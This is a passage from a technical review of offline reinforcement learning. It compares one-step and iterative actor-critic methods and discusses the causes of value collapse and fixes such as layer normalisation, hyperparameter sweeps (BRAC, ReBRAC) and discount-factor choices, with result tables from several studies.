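The one-step version stops there. The multi-step version estimates the values of the new policy, uses them to improve the policy, and repeats this for five rounds. The iterative version alternates between updating the critic and the policy throughout training, with two critic updates for each policy update. Most published actor-critic methods, including BRAC and BEAR, are iterative.

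The penalty applies to the policy alone, so it can't pull the value estimates down directly, as it can in KL-Control.

### One step against many

Brandfonbrener and colleagues tried six regularisation strengths between 0.03 and 10 for each version and dataset, and picked the best by running the policies in the simulator. The table gives normalised scores averaged over ten seeds.

| Dataset | One-step | Multi-step | Iterative |
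|---|---|---|---|
| halfcheetah-medium | 55.6 | 40.8 | 47.4 |
| walker2d-medium | 85.6 | 75.9 | 75.4 |
| hopper-medium | 83.3 | 53.0 | 54.2 |
| halfcheetah-medium-expert | 93.5 | 93.6 | 93.6 |
| walker2d-medium-expert | 110.9 | 76.3 | 108.2 |
| hopper-medium-expert | 102.1 | 101.3 | 82.7 |
| halfcheetah-random | 6.9 | 13.7 | 16.3 |
| walker2d-random | 6.1 | 5.0 | 5.1 |
| hopper-random | 7.8 | 15.4 | 9.7 |

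On the medium and medium-expert data, the one-step agent either clearly beat the iterative agent or scored within a fraction of a point of it. The iterative agent's results already used the best of six values of $\alpha$, so tuning $\alpha$ over this range did not close the gaps of 8 points on halfcheetah-medium and 29 on hopper-medium.

In the training curves, the iterative agent often improved at first and then collapsed when the penalty was weak. A strong penalty prevented the collapse, but all three versions then scored about the same because none of them moved far from the data. The one-step agent's score changed much less with $\alpha$, and its best $\alpha$ was usually lower.

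The iterative agent starts from the behaviour policy's Q-function, so its first updates are much like the one-step agent's. This probably explains why it improves before it crashes. The later updates, which use re-estimated values, cause the crash.

The one-step version also has a theoretical guarantee, and Brandfonbrener and colleagues know of no equivalent for the other two. The guarantee is a lower bound on the new policy's improvement over the behaviour policy. The bound subtracts a penalty for distance from the data. At $\gamma = 0.99$, this penalty is 198 times the largest average advantage in any state, multiplied by the share of probability that the policy has moved. The bound can therefore guarantee an improvement only if the policy moves less than about 0.5% of its probability on average. In practice $\alpha$ replaces this large multiplier, so the guarantee explains the form of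 the objective but not the scores.

The iterative version had none of the usual safeguards, such as a second critic or early stopping. It still scored about as well as earlier regularised actor-critic methods, so it represents them fairly, though not all later methods.

### Errors that grow with distance from the data

Brandfonbrener and colleagues attribute the collapse to two causes. One is distribution shift. As the policy moves away from the data, less of the data is relevant to the actions it takes, so its values become harder to estimate.

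To measure this separately, they saved 90 policies from iterative runs on halfcheetah-medium, with various strengths and seeds. They then generated 1,000 new trajectories with the cloned behaviour policy and trained a critic from scratch on them for each saved policy. These critics shared neither data nor weights with the ones used in training. To find the true values, they ran each policy in the simulator from 1,000 recorded state-action pairs.

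The squared error of the new critics rose with the policy's KL divergence from the data and generally grew during training. So replacing the critic, even with one trained on new data of the same kind, doesn't remove the problem. A large $\alpha$ kept both the divergence and the error low. But a policy that close to the data gains little from re-estimated values, because the behaviour policy's values are about as useful for improving it.

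### Errors that the policy seeks out

The other cause is iterative error exploitation. The new critics made larger errors as the policy moved away, but they did not share the training critic's bias towards overestimation. That bias came from repeatedly optimising the policy against the training critic on the same data.

The argument behind this treats the errors as extra rewards. Suppose that the critic's estimate misses its target by $\varepsilon(s,a)$ at each state and action:

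$$\hat Q^\pi(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[\hat Q^\pi(s',a')\right] + \varepsilon(s,a)$$

Here $a'$ is the policy's action in the next state. If the errors come from the dataset, they should be similar for every policy, and the derivation assumes that they are identical. The term $\varepsilon$ then enters the equation exactly as the reward does. Substituting the equation into itself again and again gives

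$$\hat Q^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) + \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\,\varepsilon(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

The estimate $\hat Q$ is the true value plus the discounted sum of errors along the policy's path. A policy that maximises $\hat Q$ therefore maximises the errors as well as the rewards, which favours actions that lead to large positive errors.

Suppose that $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 in some region that the dataset rarely covers and zero elsewhere, with $\gamma = 0.99$. If the behaviour policy spends 1% of its time in the region, its estimated value is too high by about 0.1. For a policy that has learned to stay there, the estimate is too high by 10, even though the critic's error at each step is the same. The one-step agent uses the behaviour policy's values, which contain little of this error.

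Assuming identical errors across policies is a rough approximation, but the argument only requires the errors to be highly correlated. Reusing the same data makes this likely, as does starting each round from the previous critic, which carries its errors forward.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues illustrate this with a 15-by-15 grid of states. The top right corner gives a reward of 1, and the states along the left and bottom walls give a random reward with mean −0.5 and standard deviation 1. The agent knows the transition dynamics and estimates only the rewards, from 100 episodes of 100 steps. The behaviour policy follows the best policy 20% of the time and moves at random otherwise.

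Some bad states look good by chance. If the data contain four records of an action at a wall, their average reward is above zero about 16% of the time. In the run shown in the paper, the first improved policy had the highest true value, and later ones did worse as they moved toward overestimated states. The values were stored in a table and calculated exactly, with the strength fixed at $\alpha = 0.1$. Iterative error exploitation can therefore occur without a neural network or diverging values.

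### When more steps help

Changing only the behaviour policy reverses the result. In a second version of the grid, the behaviour policy heads down and left 20% of the time, toward the noisy walls and away from the good corner. Several steps of improvement then do much better than one. The data include more samples from the walls, so the reward estimates there are more accurate. The behaviour policy also rarely reaches the good corner, so its Q-function contains little information about how to get there from far away, and it takes more steps to carry that information back.

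The halfcheetah-random result fits this explanation. Random behaviour covers many actions, which keeps the errors small, but its own values give little information about good behaviour. Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested the explanation by mixing trajectories from halfcheetah-random and halfcheetah-medium in seven proportions at a fixed dataset size. The iterative agent outperformed the one-step agent on purely random data, but the one-step agent did better once the mix included a small share of medium data.

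Coverage doesn't explain all the results. The medium-replay datasets come from many policies, yet the one-step KL method scored 71.6 on walker2d and 71.0 on hopper, against 26.7 and 48.6 for the best iterative methods in the original D4RL tests. It scored lower only on halfcheetah, with 42.4 against 47.7. These scores come from different implementations, so part of the gap may not be due to the number of steps. Brandfonbrener and colleagues say they can't predict exactly when one step will be better. Even where iterative training won with a score of 16.3, it was still far from expert play.

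### A trained agent that forgets how to play

On Atari, Ostrovski and colleagues isolated a failure that remains even without iterative improvement. Their passive agents generally failed to learn from the same data that their active counterparts learned from. They call this the tandem effect. In a stricter version, the "forked tandem", they copied a trained agent with all its weights, froze the original, and trained the copy on data from the frozen agent's play.

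The copy began at the original's level and had a steady supply of data from the policy it started with, but its performance still fell rapidly in all but the easiest games. The decline was slower when the researchers instead froze the stored data at the moment of copying, probably because that data came from several stages of training and covered more actions.

Ostrovski and colleagues then removed the usual suspected causes of the collapse. They first trained the copy with SARSA, which estimates the behaviour policy's values, as the one-step agent does, and has no maximum in its targets. The copy collapsed just as badly. They then trained it to predict the returns that the original actually got, which involves no bootstrapping. The prediction error fell, but the copy's play still collapsed.

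This happens because a critic can be accurate for the usual actions and still misjudge those the original agent almost never took. In the ordinary tandem experiment, the two agents gave similar values to typical actions but disagreed about the best action in more than 75% of states on average. Strong and growing overestimation appeared in only about 12 of the 57 games, so most of these failures occurred without it.

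Other tests point to how the network generalises from narrow data:

- More training on the same data made the passive agent worse, so it was not undertrained.
- More random actions by the active agent helped the passive one. Sticky actions, which add randomness to the game but no new choices to the data, made no real difference.
- On small control tasks, wider networks had a smaller gap and deeper ones a larger gap.
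- When the passive agent borrowed the active agent's lower layers and trained only the last one, it played as well as the active agent.
- Switching the optimiser to Adam improved both agents but left the gap between them.

None of these agents had a policy constraint, so the results don't show that a constrained agent would forget in the same way. Ostrovski and colleagues limit their conjecture to training without strong regularisation.

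### One step on Atari

*Regularized Behavior Value Estimation* (Gulcehre, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2021) reports more success with a one-step method on Atari. Behaviour value estimation learns the behaviour policy's values with the SARSA target and takes the highest-valued action only at deployment. On the full data for nine games, it scored about the same as double DQN, a version of DQN designed to reduce overestimation. On small subsets of the data, it scored considerably better, and its overestimation was lower by orders of magnitude.

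This is almost the same procedure that collapsed in the forked tandem. The data probably made the difference, since here they came from an agent's whole course of training instead of one frozen player. Stopping after one step prevents the policy from exploiting the same errors repeatedly, but the last step still compares actions that the data may not contain. A one-step method therefore still needs good coverage or a constraint, such as the KL penalty Brandfonbrener and colleagues used.

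Gulcehre and colleagues add a ranking term for this purpose. It penalises the network whenever another action's value exceeds the recorded action's value or comes within 0.05 of it, and it gives more weight to data from successful episodes. In their tests, adding the ranking term improved scores more than switching from Q-learning to behaviour values, and doing both worked best. Q-learning with the ranking term still overestimated severely on small datasets, so the network could choose better actions without accurate values.

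They also varied coverage directly, using one expert's data from a 3D navigation task. Trained on the expert's own play, behaviour cloning beat every offline RL method. When a quarter of the actions were random, cloning got much worse, while behaviour value estimation with ranking did about as well as cloning had on the clean data.

### A prior that becomes too certain

The experiments so far concern errors in the value estimates, but the reference policy in the KL penalty can also be wrong. In *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022) studied agents that learn online but start with a prior cloned from a few expert demonstrations.

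For continuous actions, the clone usually outputs a normal distribution with mean $\mu_0$ and standard deviation $\sigma_0$ in each state. If the policy has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, then for a single action dimension

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,p) = \ln\frac{\sigma_0}{\sigma} + \frac{\sigma^2 + (\mu-\mu_0)^2}{2\sigma_0^2} - \frac{1}{2}$$

Dividing by $\sigma_0^2$ makes the penalty very sensitive to the clone's variance. If the policy's standard deviation is 0.1 and its mean is 0.2 away from the clone's, the penalty is 2.0 when the clone's variance is 0.01 and 23.3 when it is 0.001. The same drop in variance increases the gradient that pulls each action back toward the clone's mean tenfold.

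Rudner and colleagues found that when a clone is fitted to demonstrations by maximum likelihood, its variance shrinks toward zero in states far from those demonstrations. The variance should be high there to reflect the clone's uncertainty. As a result, the penalty is strongest where the clone has the least data, and it forces the agent to copy poor actions.

To check that the variance was responsible, they fixed a clone's mean at a level that earned 60% of the best performance and set its variance to 0.01, 0.005 or 0.001. At lower variances, the penalty and gradients exploded, and returns rose more slowly or collapsed. Variances below 0.001 caused numerical overflow.

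In a door-opening task with a simulated hand, several priors had the same mean and differed only in how their variance was computed. The mean by itself succeeded about 80% of the time. With a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows away from the data, the trained agent succeeded nearly 100% of the time. With ensembles of networks or with dropout, it succeeded at most 20% of the time and eventually got worse, although all these priors had a minimum variance of about 0.01. A minimum variance limits the size of the penalty, but it doesn't make the cloned policy less certain in unfamiliar states.

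The effect should be milder offline, because an offline agent computes its penalty at recorded states, where the clone has data, whereas an online agent also visits new ones. But if the behaviour policy was almost deterministic, a good clone has a tiny variance at the recorded states too. The Gaussian process is also slow. With 15,000 demonstration steps, it raised the time for one stage of training from 12 to 47 seconds. The computation needed to evaluate it grows with the square of the number of records, which is a serious obstacle for a dataset of a million transitions.

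In methods that use value penalties, an exploding divergence would also lower the value estimates, because the penalties add up over an episode. This is an inference from the form of Rudner and colleagues' objective; they concentrate on the policy's gradients and returns and did not measure this effect.

### Updates that feed on themselves

The earlier two-state example diverged because each increase in one value raised that value's target by even more. In *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL*, Yue, Lu and colleagues (2023) call this self-excitation and turn the idea into a test for neural networks.

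Let $x$ be a recorded state and action, and let $x^*$ be the next state with the action that the policy would take there. The similarity $G(x,x^*)$ is the dot product of the network's gradients at the two points. When a small update raises the value at $x$ by 1, the value at $x^*$ changes by $G(x^*,x)/G(x,x)$, which is the spillover from the earlier example. The target rises faster than the estimate if

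$$\gamma\,G(x^*,x) > G(x,x)$$

For a whole dataset, the same comparison uses the matrix $\gamma G(X^*,X) - G(X,X)$, where $X$ and $X^*$ collect all such points. Training diverges if any eigenvalue of this matrix has a positive real part. In experiments with different discount factors, the runs that diverged were those with a positive largest eigenvalue.

In a simple case, the theory can predict when training will fail. For a two-layer network trained by plain gradient descent, Yue and colleagues fitted a line to the inverse of the value between updates 450 and 500. The line reached zero at update 605, which is when the network broke down. Values grow more slowly with Adam, and in a three-layer network they grew roughly with the cube of training time.

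These predictions apply to late training, when the policy's actions have stopped changing, and they leave out policy constraints and slowly updated target networks. They describe a mechanism that can occur in practice, but not when a typical offline method will collapse.

Changing the value at one point often has a large effect on values elsewhere because standard networks become nearly linear far from their training data. In a two-dimensional example, a change at a point near the origin moved the value at a distant corner about 4.5 times as much. Actions at the edge of the permitted range therefore get inflated values, and the policy moves to them.

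Yue and colleagues address this by adding layer normalisation to the critic. It rescales the signals in each layer to a standard mean and spread, which stops them from growing with distance. The similarity then peaks at the trained point and fades further away. Weight decay and dropout did not prevent divergence in their test. A cloning penalty reduced the self-excitation, but it also held the policy close to the data.

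### What happens when the critic changes

This trade-off can matter a great deal in AntMaze, where a four-legged robot must find its way through a maze and gets a reward only at the goal. Yue and colleagues tested Diff-QL, which combines Q-learning with a cloning term and uses a generative model as its policy, on one large maze with cloning coefficients from 0.5 to 10. At 0.5 the agent learned to score, but then its value estimates diverged and its score dropped to zero. The agent trained at 10 kept imitating the poor behaviour in the data and scored zero throughout. With layer normalisation, the agent at 0.5 learned and stayed stable.

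The next table compares the best-checkpoint scores from the original Diff-QL paper with the average scores of the last ten checkpoints when Yue and colleagues ran the official code.

| Maze | Diff-QL, best checkpoint | Diff-QL, last ten | With layer normalisation, last ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| medium-play | 79.8 | 0.0 | 85.6 |
| medium-diverse | 82.0 | 6.4 | 83.9 |
| large-play | 49.0 | 1.6 | 65.4 |
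| large-diverse | 61.7 | 4.4 | 67.1 |
| average of all six mazes | 75.4 | 29.6 | 80.8 |

In four of the six mazes, the agent performed well at its best checkpoint but had almost completely collapsed by the end of training. Changing the critic fixed this without a stronger penalty. Someone who tuned only the cloning coefficient could have concluded that the method had no stable setting on such a task.

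Layer normalisation also helps when data are scarce. Yue and colleagues kept a random 1% of the transitions in nine D4RL locomotion datasets. Every method they tried diverged, including those with policy constraints. With layer normalisation, the total score over the nine datasets rose from 50 to 300 for CQL and from 70 to 228 for TD3+BC, though the new totals still average only about 33 and 25 points per dataset. Layer normalisation made little difference with all the data.

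*AdamO* (Qiao, Yue and colleagues, 2026) attributes part of the problem to the optimiser. Adam updates the weights using a running average of past gradients, so an old error can keep affecting the weights after the current error has changed. The paper derives a stability condition that accounts for this running average, again for the late stage of training. Its optimiser, also called AdamO, adds a correction that keeps the rows or columns of each weight matrix nearly perpendicular and of similar length, which limits how much a layer can amplify its input. AdamO applies this correction outside Adam's running averages and uses a budget to limit how far it can work against the main objective.

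The table gives average scores. The locomotion datasets have only 10,000 samples each, and pen-human has recordings of people turning a pen with a simulated hand.

| Method and data | Adam | Adam with layer normalisation | AdamO |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD3+BC, nine locomotion datasets | 29.6 | 59.7 | 66.1 |
| TD3+BC, six mazes | 19.9 | 38.8 | 41.6 |
| TD3+BC, pen-human | −4.1 | 69.3 | 83.1 |
| IQL, nine locomotion datasets | 47.3 | 47.0 | 53.6 |

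For TD3+BC on locomotion, layer normalisation alone gives about four fifths of AdamO's improvement. Layer normalisation gives no improvement on average for IQL, which uses only recorded actions in its targets and so has less divergence to prevent. AdamO also gives a smaller improvement for ReBRAC, a later version of TD3+BC that already has layer normalisation. With AdamO, ReBRAC's locomotion average rose from 63.8 to 70.8, but its hand-manipulation average fell from 26.2 to 25.6.

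Qiao and colleagues set the strength of AdamO's correction to 1 for the small locomotion datasets and for the human and cloned hand-manipulation data, but to 0.0001 for the mazes. If the correction is too weak, the values still collapse, and if it is too strong, the agent learns less. AdamO therefore moves some of the tuning from the policy penalty to the critic.

*Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not* (Bu, Peng and colleagues, 2026), a study of online training, suggests that divergence can also depend on luck. The study ran SAC with very wide critics and four updates per environment step. On walker2d, 31 of 64 runs with identical settings diverged within 80,000 steps, and values were still climbing in nearly all the others. How quickly values grew in the first 15,000 steps helped predict which runs would diverge soonest. Whether most of the critic's units had stopped responding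 did not help predict this, and some agents kept improving in that state.

Bu and colleagues also compared 32 pairs of runs with and without layer normalisation. Layer normalisation reduced the number of diverging runs from 17 to 0 but lowered the median return, so stable values don't guarantee a better policy. The agents could collect new data, so the exact rates don't apply to offline training, but a single run at each setting could also mislead there.

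### Upward and downward failures

These experiments describe several kinds of collapse, which differ in what happens to the value estimates.

| Cause | Direction of the values | Where it appeared | What helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative error exploitation | up | KL-penalised agents on halfcheetah-medium | a stronger penalty, or only one step |
| Self-excitation | up, without limit | TD3+BC and Diff-QL | layer normalisation, AdamO |
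| Wrong ranking of rare actions | often no large drift | passive agents on Atari | wider coverage, some of the agent's own data |
| A prior that is too certain | down, if the penalty enters the targets | online learning from demonstrations | a prior that is less certain away from the data |

Scores crashed similarly in Brandfonbrener and colleagues' experiments and with KL-Control, but the estimated values rose in their experiments and fell with KL-Control. Error exploitation doesn't explain that fall, because a policy that exploits errors favours actions whose values are overestimated.

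An overly certain cloned prior would push towards collapse, but it explains collapse less well in KL-Control than in an actor-critic method with a value penalty. The actor-critic target subtracts the penalty for the actor's current choice, however bad it is. KL-Control uses the soft value over all actions, which is never lower than the average Q-value under the prior. If the prior is nearly certain of one action, the soft value stays close to that action's Q-value or above it, so the prior's certainty alone can't make the values sink.

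This leaves the minimum over dropout masks as the most likely source of the fall, though self-excitation may have made it worse. Yue and colleagues' condition doesn't depend on the sign of the error, so a fall can reinforce itself just as a rise can. In ordinary Q-learning, the maximum over actions offers some protection, because the target switches to another action when one action's value drops. Taking the lowest of several estimates weakens that protection. Nobody has tested this on KL-Control, for example by giving it a layer-normalised critic.

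The direction of the collapse also affects which setting to tune. A stronger penalty prevented the upward crash on halfcheetah-medium, but also limited the improvement. There is no comparable evidence that $c$ is the right setting to change for KL-Control's downward fall, and the number of masks or the discount factor may matter more.

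## How much stability full hyperparameter sweeps recover

The most generous test of tuning is to try every candidate setting in the real environment and keep the best. If a method still fails, either no good setting exists or the search missed it. Wu and colleagues ran such a sweep in 2019 with their BRAC framework, on methods that included a KL value penalty and BCQ.

### Thirty settings per robot

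The experiments used four simulated robots: half-cheetah, hopper, walker2d and the four-legged ant. For each robot, SAC was trained online and stopped partway, and five datasets of a million transitions each were recorded. One dataset contains only transitions from the partly trained policy. In the other four, 40% of the transitions come from that policy, 40% from a noisy version of it, and 20% from random actions.

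Early experiments had shown that the policy's learning rate and the regularisation strength both matter a lot. Wu and colleagues therefore tried six learning rates, from 0.000003 to 0.001, with five strengths across a 100-fold range (0.1 to 10 for KL). They ran five seeds and, for each robot, chose the single setting with the best average over its five datasets. The score is the average of the last ten evaluations in training, so a policy that peaked early and then collapsed would score badly.

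The table gives returns averaged over the five datasets for each robot. The KL, MMD and Wasserstein rows use a fixed penalty weight and the lower of two critics' value estimates, while BEAR adapts its weight and mixes the lowest and highest estimates from four critics.

| Method | Ant | Half-cheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partly trained policy, without noise | 1,241 | 4,206 | 1,202 | 1,439 |
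| Behaviour cloning | 1,251 | 3,908 | 559 | 1,205 |
| SAC with no constraint | below 0 | 5,883 | 453 | 140 |
| BCQ | 1,781 | 5,559 | 1,603 | 1,959 |
| BEAR | 2,015 | 5,326 | 1,476 | 2,536 |
| KL, policy regularisation | 2,233 | 6,074 | 2,040 | 2,860 |
| KL, value penalty | 2,561 | 6,169 | 2,389 | 3,096 |
| MMD, value penalty | 2,684 | 6,300 | 2,036 | 3,090 |
| Wasserstein, value penalty | 2,487 | 5,987 | 1,957 | 2,795 |

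Wu and colleagues tested four distances (MMD, Wasserstein and two ways of estimating KL), each as a value penalty and as policy regularisation. On each of the 20 datasets, all eight variants had a higher average score than the partly trained policy, so a stable setting existed for every kind of penalty on these robots. No distance was consistently best, and those designed to match only the support of the data brought no clear benefit. Wu and colleagues suspect that the noise in such data produces more variety in states than in the actions within any one state.

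The value penalty usually scored slightly higher than policy regularisation. With KL it did so on 19 of the 20 datasets, but it was also slightly more sensitive to its settings. Distances that need a second, adversarially trained network were more sensitive too. A fixed penalty weight was consistently but modestly better than BEAR's adaptive weight. Agents with a single critic sometimes failed to learn at all, while four critics were only marginally better than two.

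In a footnote, Wu and colleagues warn that KL looked worse than MMD when they gave it the settings that had suited MMD. The MMD weights in their sweep ran from 3 to 300, and the middle one, 30, is three times the strongest KL penalty they tried. Comparing the two at a single shared weight would therefore have reflected the weight chosen more than the distance used.

The sweep is limited evidence of stability because the five datasets for each robot all come from the same policy, which makes it easier for one setting to suit them all. Even so, BEAR's chosen setting scored 0 on the noise-free hopper data, probably because its values overflowed, and between 1,620 and 2,213 on the other four hopper datasets. On smaller datasets, Wu and colleagues struggled to find any setting that worked consistently across random seeds. They did not study this further, but it suggests that there may be no good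 setting when data are scarce. They also tried and failed to choose settings using the learned Q-values.

### Why BCQ lost here and won on Atari

The KL value penalty beat BCQ on all 20 datasets in the BRAC study, whereas BCQ beat KL-Control in all nine Atari games. The obvious difference is tuning, since Fujimoto and colleagues tested KL-Control at only one setting. Tuning may explain why the KL penalty didn't collapse on the robots, but it can explain the change in ranking only if it helps KL more than BCQ, because BCQ also had 30 tuning attempts per robot in the BRAC study.

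On Atari, BCQ could win largely by copying a player that had trained for 10 million steps. Imitation was worth much less on the robots, because their data came from a partly trained policy. A tuned KL penalty roughly doubled that policy's return on three of the four robots. The robot experiments also used a different version of BCQ, for continuous actions. It relies on a generative model and a limit on how far to adjust the model's samples, and Wu and colleagues tuned only the limit. They also kept BCQ's original batch size of 100, while their own variants used 256, so BCQ trained on fewer than half as many samples. They acknowledge that more tuning might have improved BCQ.

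The critics also differ. BRAC takes the lower estimate from two separately trained critics, while KL-Control takes the lowest from five dropout masks. If the estimates are normally distributed with the same spread, the lower of two averages 0.56 standard deviations below the mean and the lowest of five averages 1.16 below, so KL-Control's target is about twice as pessimistic. Training length is a less likely explanation. BRAC ran for 500,000 updates and the Atari study for 10 million, but BRAC's target network moved 0.5% of the way to the current one at every update, a lag of about 200 updates. The Atari study refreshed its target every 8,000 updates, so by this measure errors had about twice as many rounds to spread in BRAC.

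The BRAC results therefore show that a KL value penalty doesn't always make values collapse on long tasks. They can't show that tuning $c$ would stabilise KL-Control on Atari, because BRAC differed in its critic, actions and data as well as in the amount of tuning. Separating these effects would require running KL-Control on the nine games with thirty settings each, once with its own critic and once with BRAC's, which neither study did.

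### ReBRAC and the parts around the penalty

Tarasov, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, asked how much of the progress since TD3+BC came from design details that later papers had treated as minor. Their method, ReBRAC, keeps the squared-error penalty but gives the actor and the critic separate weights. The actor maximises

$$Q(s,\pi(s)) - \beta_1\,\|\pi(s)-a\|^2$$

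and the critic's target is

$$r + \gamma\left(Q(s',a') - \beta_2\,\|a'-\hat a'\|^2\right)$$

where $a'$ is the policy's next action and $\hat a'$ the recorded one. A larger $\beta_1$ or $\beta_2$ keeps the policy closer to the data. The actor's $Q$ is normalised as in TD3+BC.

ReBRAC also has three hidden layers instead of two, layer normalisation in the critic, batches of 1,024 on the locomotion tasks, and a discount of 0.999 instead of 0.99 in AntMaze. For each locomotion and hand-manipulation dataset, Tarasov and colleagues tried 20 pairs of penalty weights with four seeds each. They then retrained with the best pair on ten new seeds and scored the final checkpoint, so lucky runs during selection did not inflate the reported scores. They tuned TD3+BC and IQL the same way.

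| Average normalised score | Locomotion | AntMaze | Hand manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD3+BC, tuned | 70.3 | 28.7 | 49.9 |
| IQL, tuned | 72.9 | 58.3 | 53.4 |
| ReBRAC, tuned | 81.2 | 76.8 | 58.6 |

In the two largest mazes, TD3+BC scored 0.0 even at the best strength in its grid, while ReBRAC scored 60.4 and 54.4. A sweep over the penalty alone would have suggested that this kind of method can't solve those mazes. Even after tuning, ReBRAC's scores there had standard deviations of about 25 points across seeds, so it wasn't fully reliable.

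Tarasov and colleagues then removed or added one part at a time. These scores come from four additional seeds, so the scores for full ReBRAC differ slightly from those in the table above.

| Version | Locomotion | AntMaze | Hand manipulation | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3+BC, untuned | 63.4 | 18.5 | 52.3 | 52.2 |
| TD3+BC, tuned | 71.8 | 27.9 | 53.5 | 58.3 |
| TD3+BC with large batches | 14.4 | 0.0 | 1.6 | 7.9 |
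| ReBRAC | 80.6 | 75.3 | 58.0 | 72.2 |
| without the actor penalty | 22.8 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 11.4 |
| without the critic penalty | 81.1 | 72.2 | 56.9 | 71.5 |
| with one shared penalty weight | 79.8 | 76.9 | 56.7 | 71.6 |
| without layer normalisation | 59.2 | 0.0 | 25.1 | 38.0 |
| without the extra layer | 78.5 | 18.1 | 59.0 | 61.9 |

Tuning the strength of TD3+BC's behaviour-cloning penalty raised its overall average by about 6 points, and ReBRAC's other changes added about 14 more. The actor penalty is essential, but the penalty inside the value targets adds less than a point, so the evidence for value penalties is weaker here than in BRAC.

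The effects of ReBRAC's design changes depend heavily on each other. Large batches ruined TD3+BC's performance but helped ReBRAC, whose locomotion average fell from 80.6 to 75.9 without them. Without layer normalisation, ReBRAC scored 59.2 on locomotion, below the 71.8 of tuned TD3+BC, which doesn't use it either. Some of ReBRAC's other changes are therefore evidently harmful unless the critic is normalised. The ablations may overstate the drop because they mostly did not retune ReBRAC's penalty strengths, and a version without layer normalisation might have done better with different ones.

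The best actor penalty varied widely between datasets. On the medium datasets it was 0.001 for half-cheetah, 0.01 for hopper and 0.05 for walker2d, a 50-fold range across datasets with the same label. In AntMaze all six values were between 0.001 and 0.003. These values were selected from a coarse grid with four seeds each, so they don't show how much performance a shared setting would lose.

A sweep can also cover too narrow a range of values. In a benchmark where the agent sees images instead of joint positions, ReBRAC's best actor penalty for all five humanoid-walking datasets was 1.0, the largest value in its grid. Plain behavioural cloning still beat it on four of the datasets and tied on the fifth, where both scored close to zero. A strong enough penalty makes ReBRAC behave much like cloning, so a larger value would probably have narrowed the gap.

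### Strength and the discount factor

A lower discount factor makes an agent short-sighted, but it also limits how far errors in the values can build up. *On the Role of Discount Factor in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) proves a bound that contains both effects for a pessimistic learner. The error from limited data grows with $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, so training at 0.95 instead of 0.99 shrinks it by a factor of 25, ignoring a logarithm. The loss from short-sightedness is then at most 80 times the largest reward, where the maximum return is 100 times that reward. This worst-case loss is usually far too pessimistic, but the bound implies that a lower discount factor should help most when data are scarce or cover the good actions poorly.

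To test this, Hu and colleagues trained TD3+BC on 50 trajectories from the medium datasets and added between 0 and 100 fragments of random behaviour. The scores are averages over three seeds.

| Noisy trajectories | Walker2d, $\gamma=0.99$ | Walker2d, $\gamma=0.95$ | Hopper, $\gamma=0.99$ | Hopper, $\gamma=0.95$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.0 | 52.2 | 52.5 | 51.0 |
| 10 | 60.9 | 45.7 | 15.4 | 47.9 |
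| 50 | 4.3 | 46.8 | 3.0 | 47.0 |
| 100 | 2.1 | 46.6 | 1.5 | 46.3 |

With a discount of 0.99, the method went from working well to failing completely as the noise increased. With a discount of 0.95, it scored a few points lower on clean data but hardly changed as noise was added. BCQ showed a similar pattern on both robots. The discount made little difference to TD3+BC on half-cheetah.

Hu and colleagues also varied the discount and TD3+BC's $\alpha$ together on half-cheetah data with random fragments. The best discount was generally higher when the cloning term was stronger, which makes sense if both settings protect against the same errors. The two aren't interchangeable, though, because pure cloning scored 0 on that data, so strengthening the cloning term enough to remove the errors would also have ruined performance.

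In AntMaze, by contrast, ReBRAC did much better with a higher discount factor. An episode can last 1,000 steps, with a reward only at the goal. A reward 1,000 steps away has a weight of 0.00004 at $\gamma = 0.99$ and 0.37 at $\gamma = 0.999$. Lowering $\gamma$ from 0.999 to 0.99 cut ReBRAC's average score from 75.3 to 21.0. But TD3+BC's score fell from 27.9 to 17.5 with the higher discount factor. Hu and colleagues, using a different method on the large maze, also got a better score with a lower discount factor, 45.7 at 0.98 compared with 37.8 at 0.99.

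A likely reason is that a high discount helps only when the critic is stable enough. A constant bias in each backup builds up to about ten times as much at 0.999 as at 0.99, and ReBRAC uses layer normalisation and a deeper network to keep such errors small. The discount is also a promising setting to change in KL-Control, because the downward bias from its dropout masks would build up to only about a fifth as much at 0.95 as at 0.99. Hu and colleagues did not test KL-Control, so this is a prediction.

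### Regularising the policy network

ReBRAC applies layer normalisation to its critic. *The Role of Deep Learning Regularizations on Actors in Offline RL* (Tarasov, Surina and Gulcehre, 2024) applied standard methods against overfitting to the actor, using IQL and a newer version of ReBRAC that trains its critic with a classification loss. With tuning on each dataset, a combination of dropout, layer normalisation and gradient noise raised ReBRAC's average score from 73.5 to 75.4. Almost all the gain came from AntMaze and the hand-manipulation tasks, while the locomotion average rose only from 81.5 to 81.7.

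A penalty on large weights raised IQL's average by more, from 60.0 to 66.7. But the researchers had first removed the dropout that IQL normally uses on the hand tasks. Their baseline scored 37.5 on those tasks, while the tuned IQL in the 2023 comparison scored 53.4, so much of the rise to 58.4 may only have made up for the missing dropout.

These methods add their own settings, which interact. Dropout helped only at rates below 0.3, and even a low rate could hurt in one of the large mazes, while some hand datasets did better with a higher one. Values that worked well for each method alone did not always work together, and adding the same three methods in a different order gave a different result. Tuning one setting at a time with the others at their defaults, or sweeping only the penalty, can therefore miss the best combination.

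### Turning values into a policy

With the same value estimates, two methods can still produce very different policies. Park, Frans and colleagues (2024), in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, compared three ways of getting a policy from a learned value function:

- advantage-weighted cloning, as in advantage-weighted regression and IQL;
- direct maximisation of the value with a cloning term, much as in TD3+BC;
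- drawing several actions from a cloned policy and taking the one with the highest value.

The study combined these with different ways of learning the values on eight tasks, varied the amount of data for each part separately, and tuned the extraction setting in every case, for a total of 15,488 training runs. The table shows four tasks, with values from IQL or SARSA, which estimates the behaviour policy's values.

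| Task and value method | Weighted cloning | Value plus cloning term | Best of several samples |
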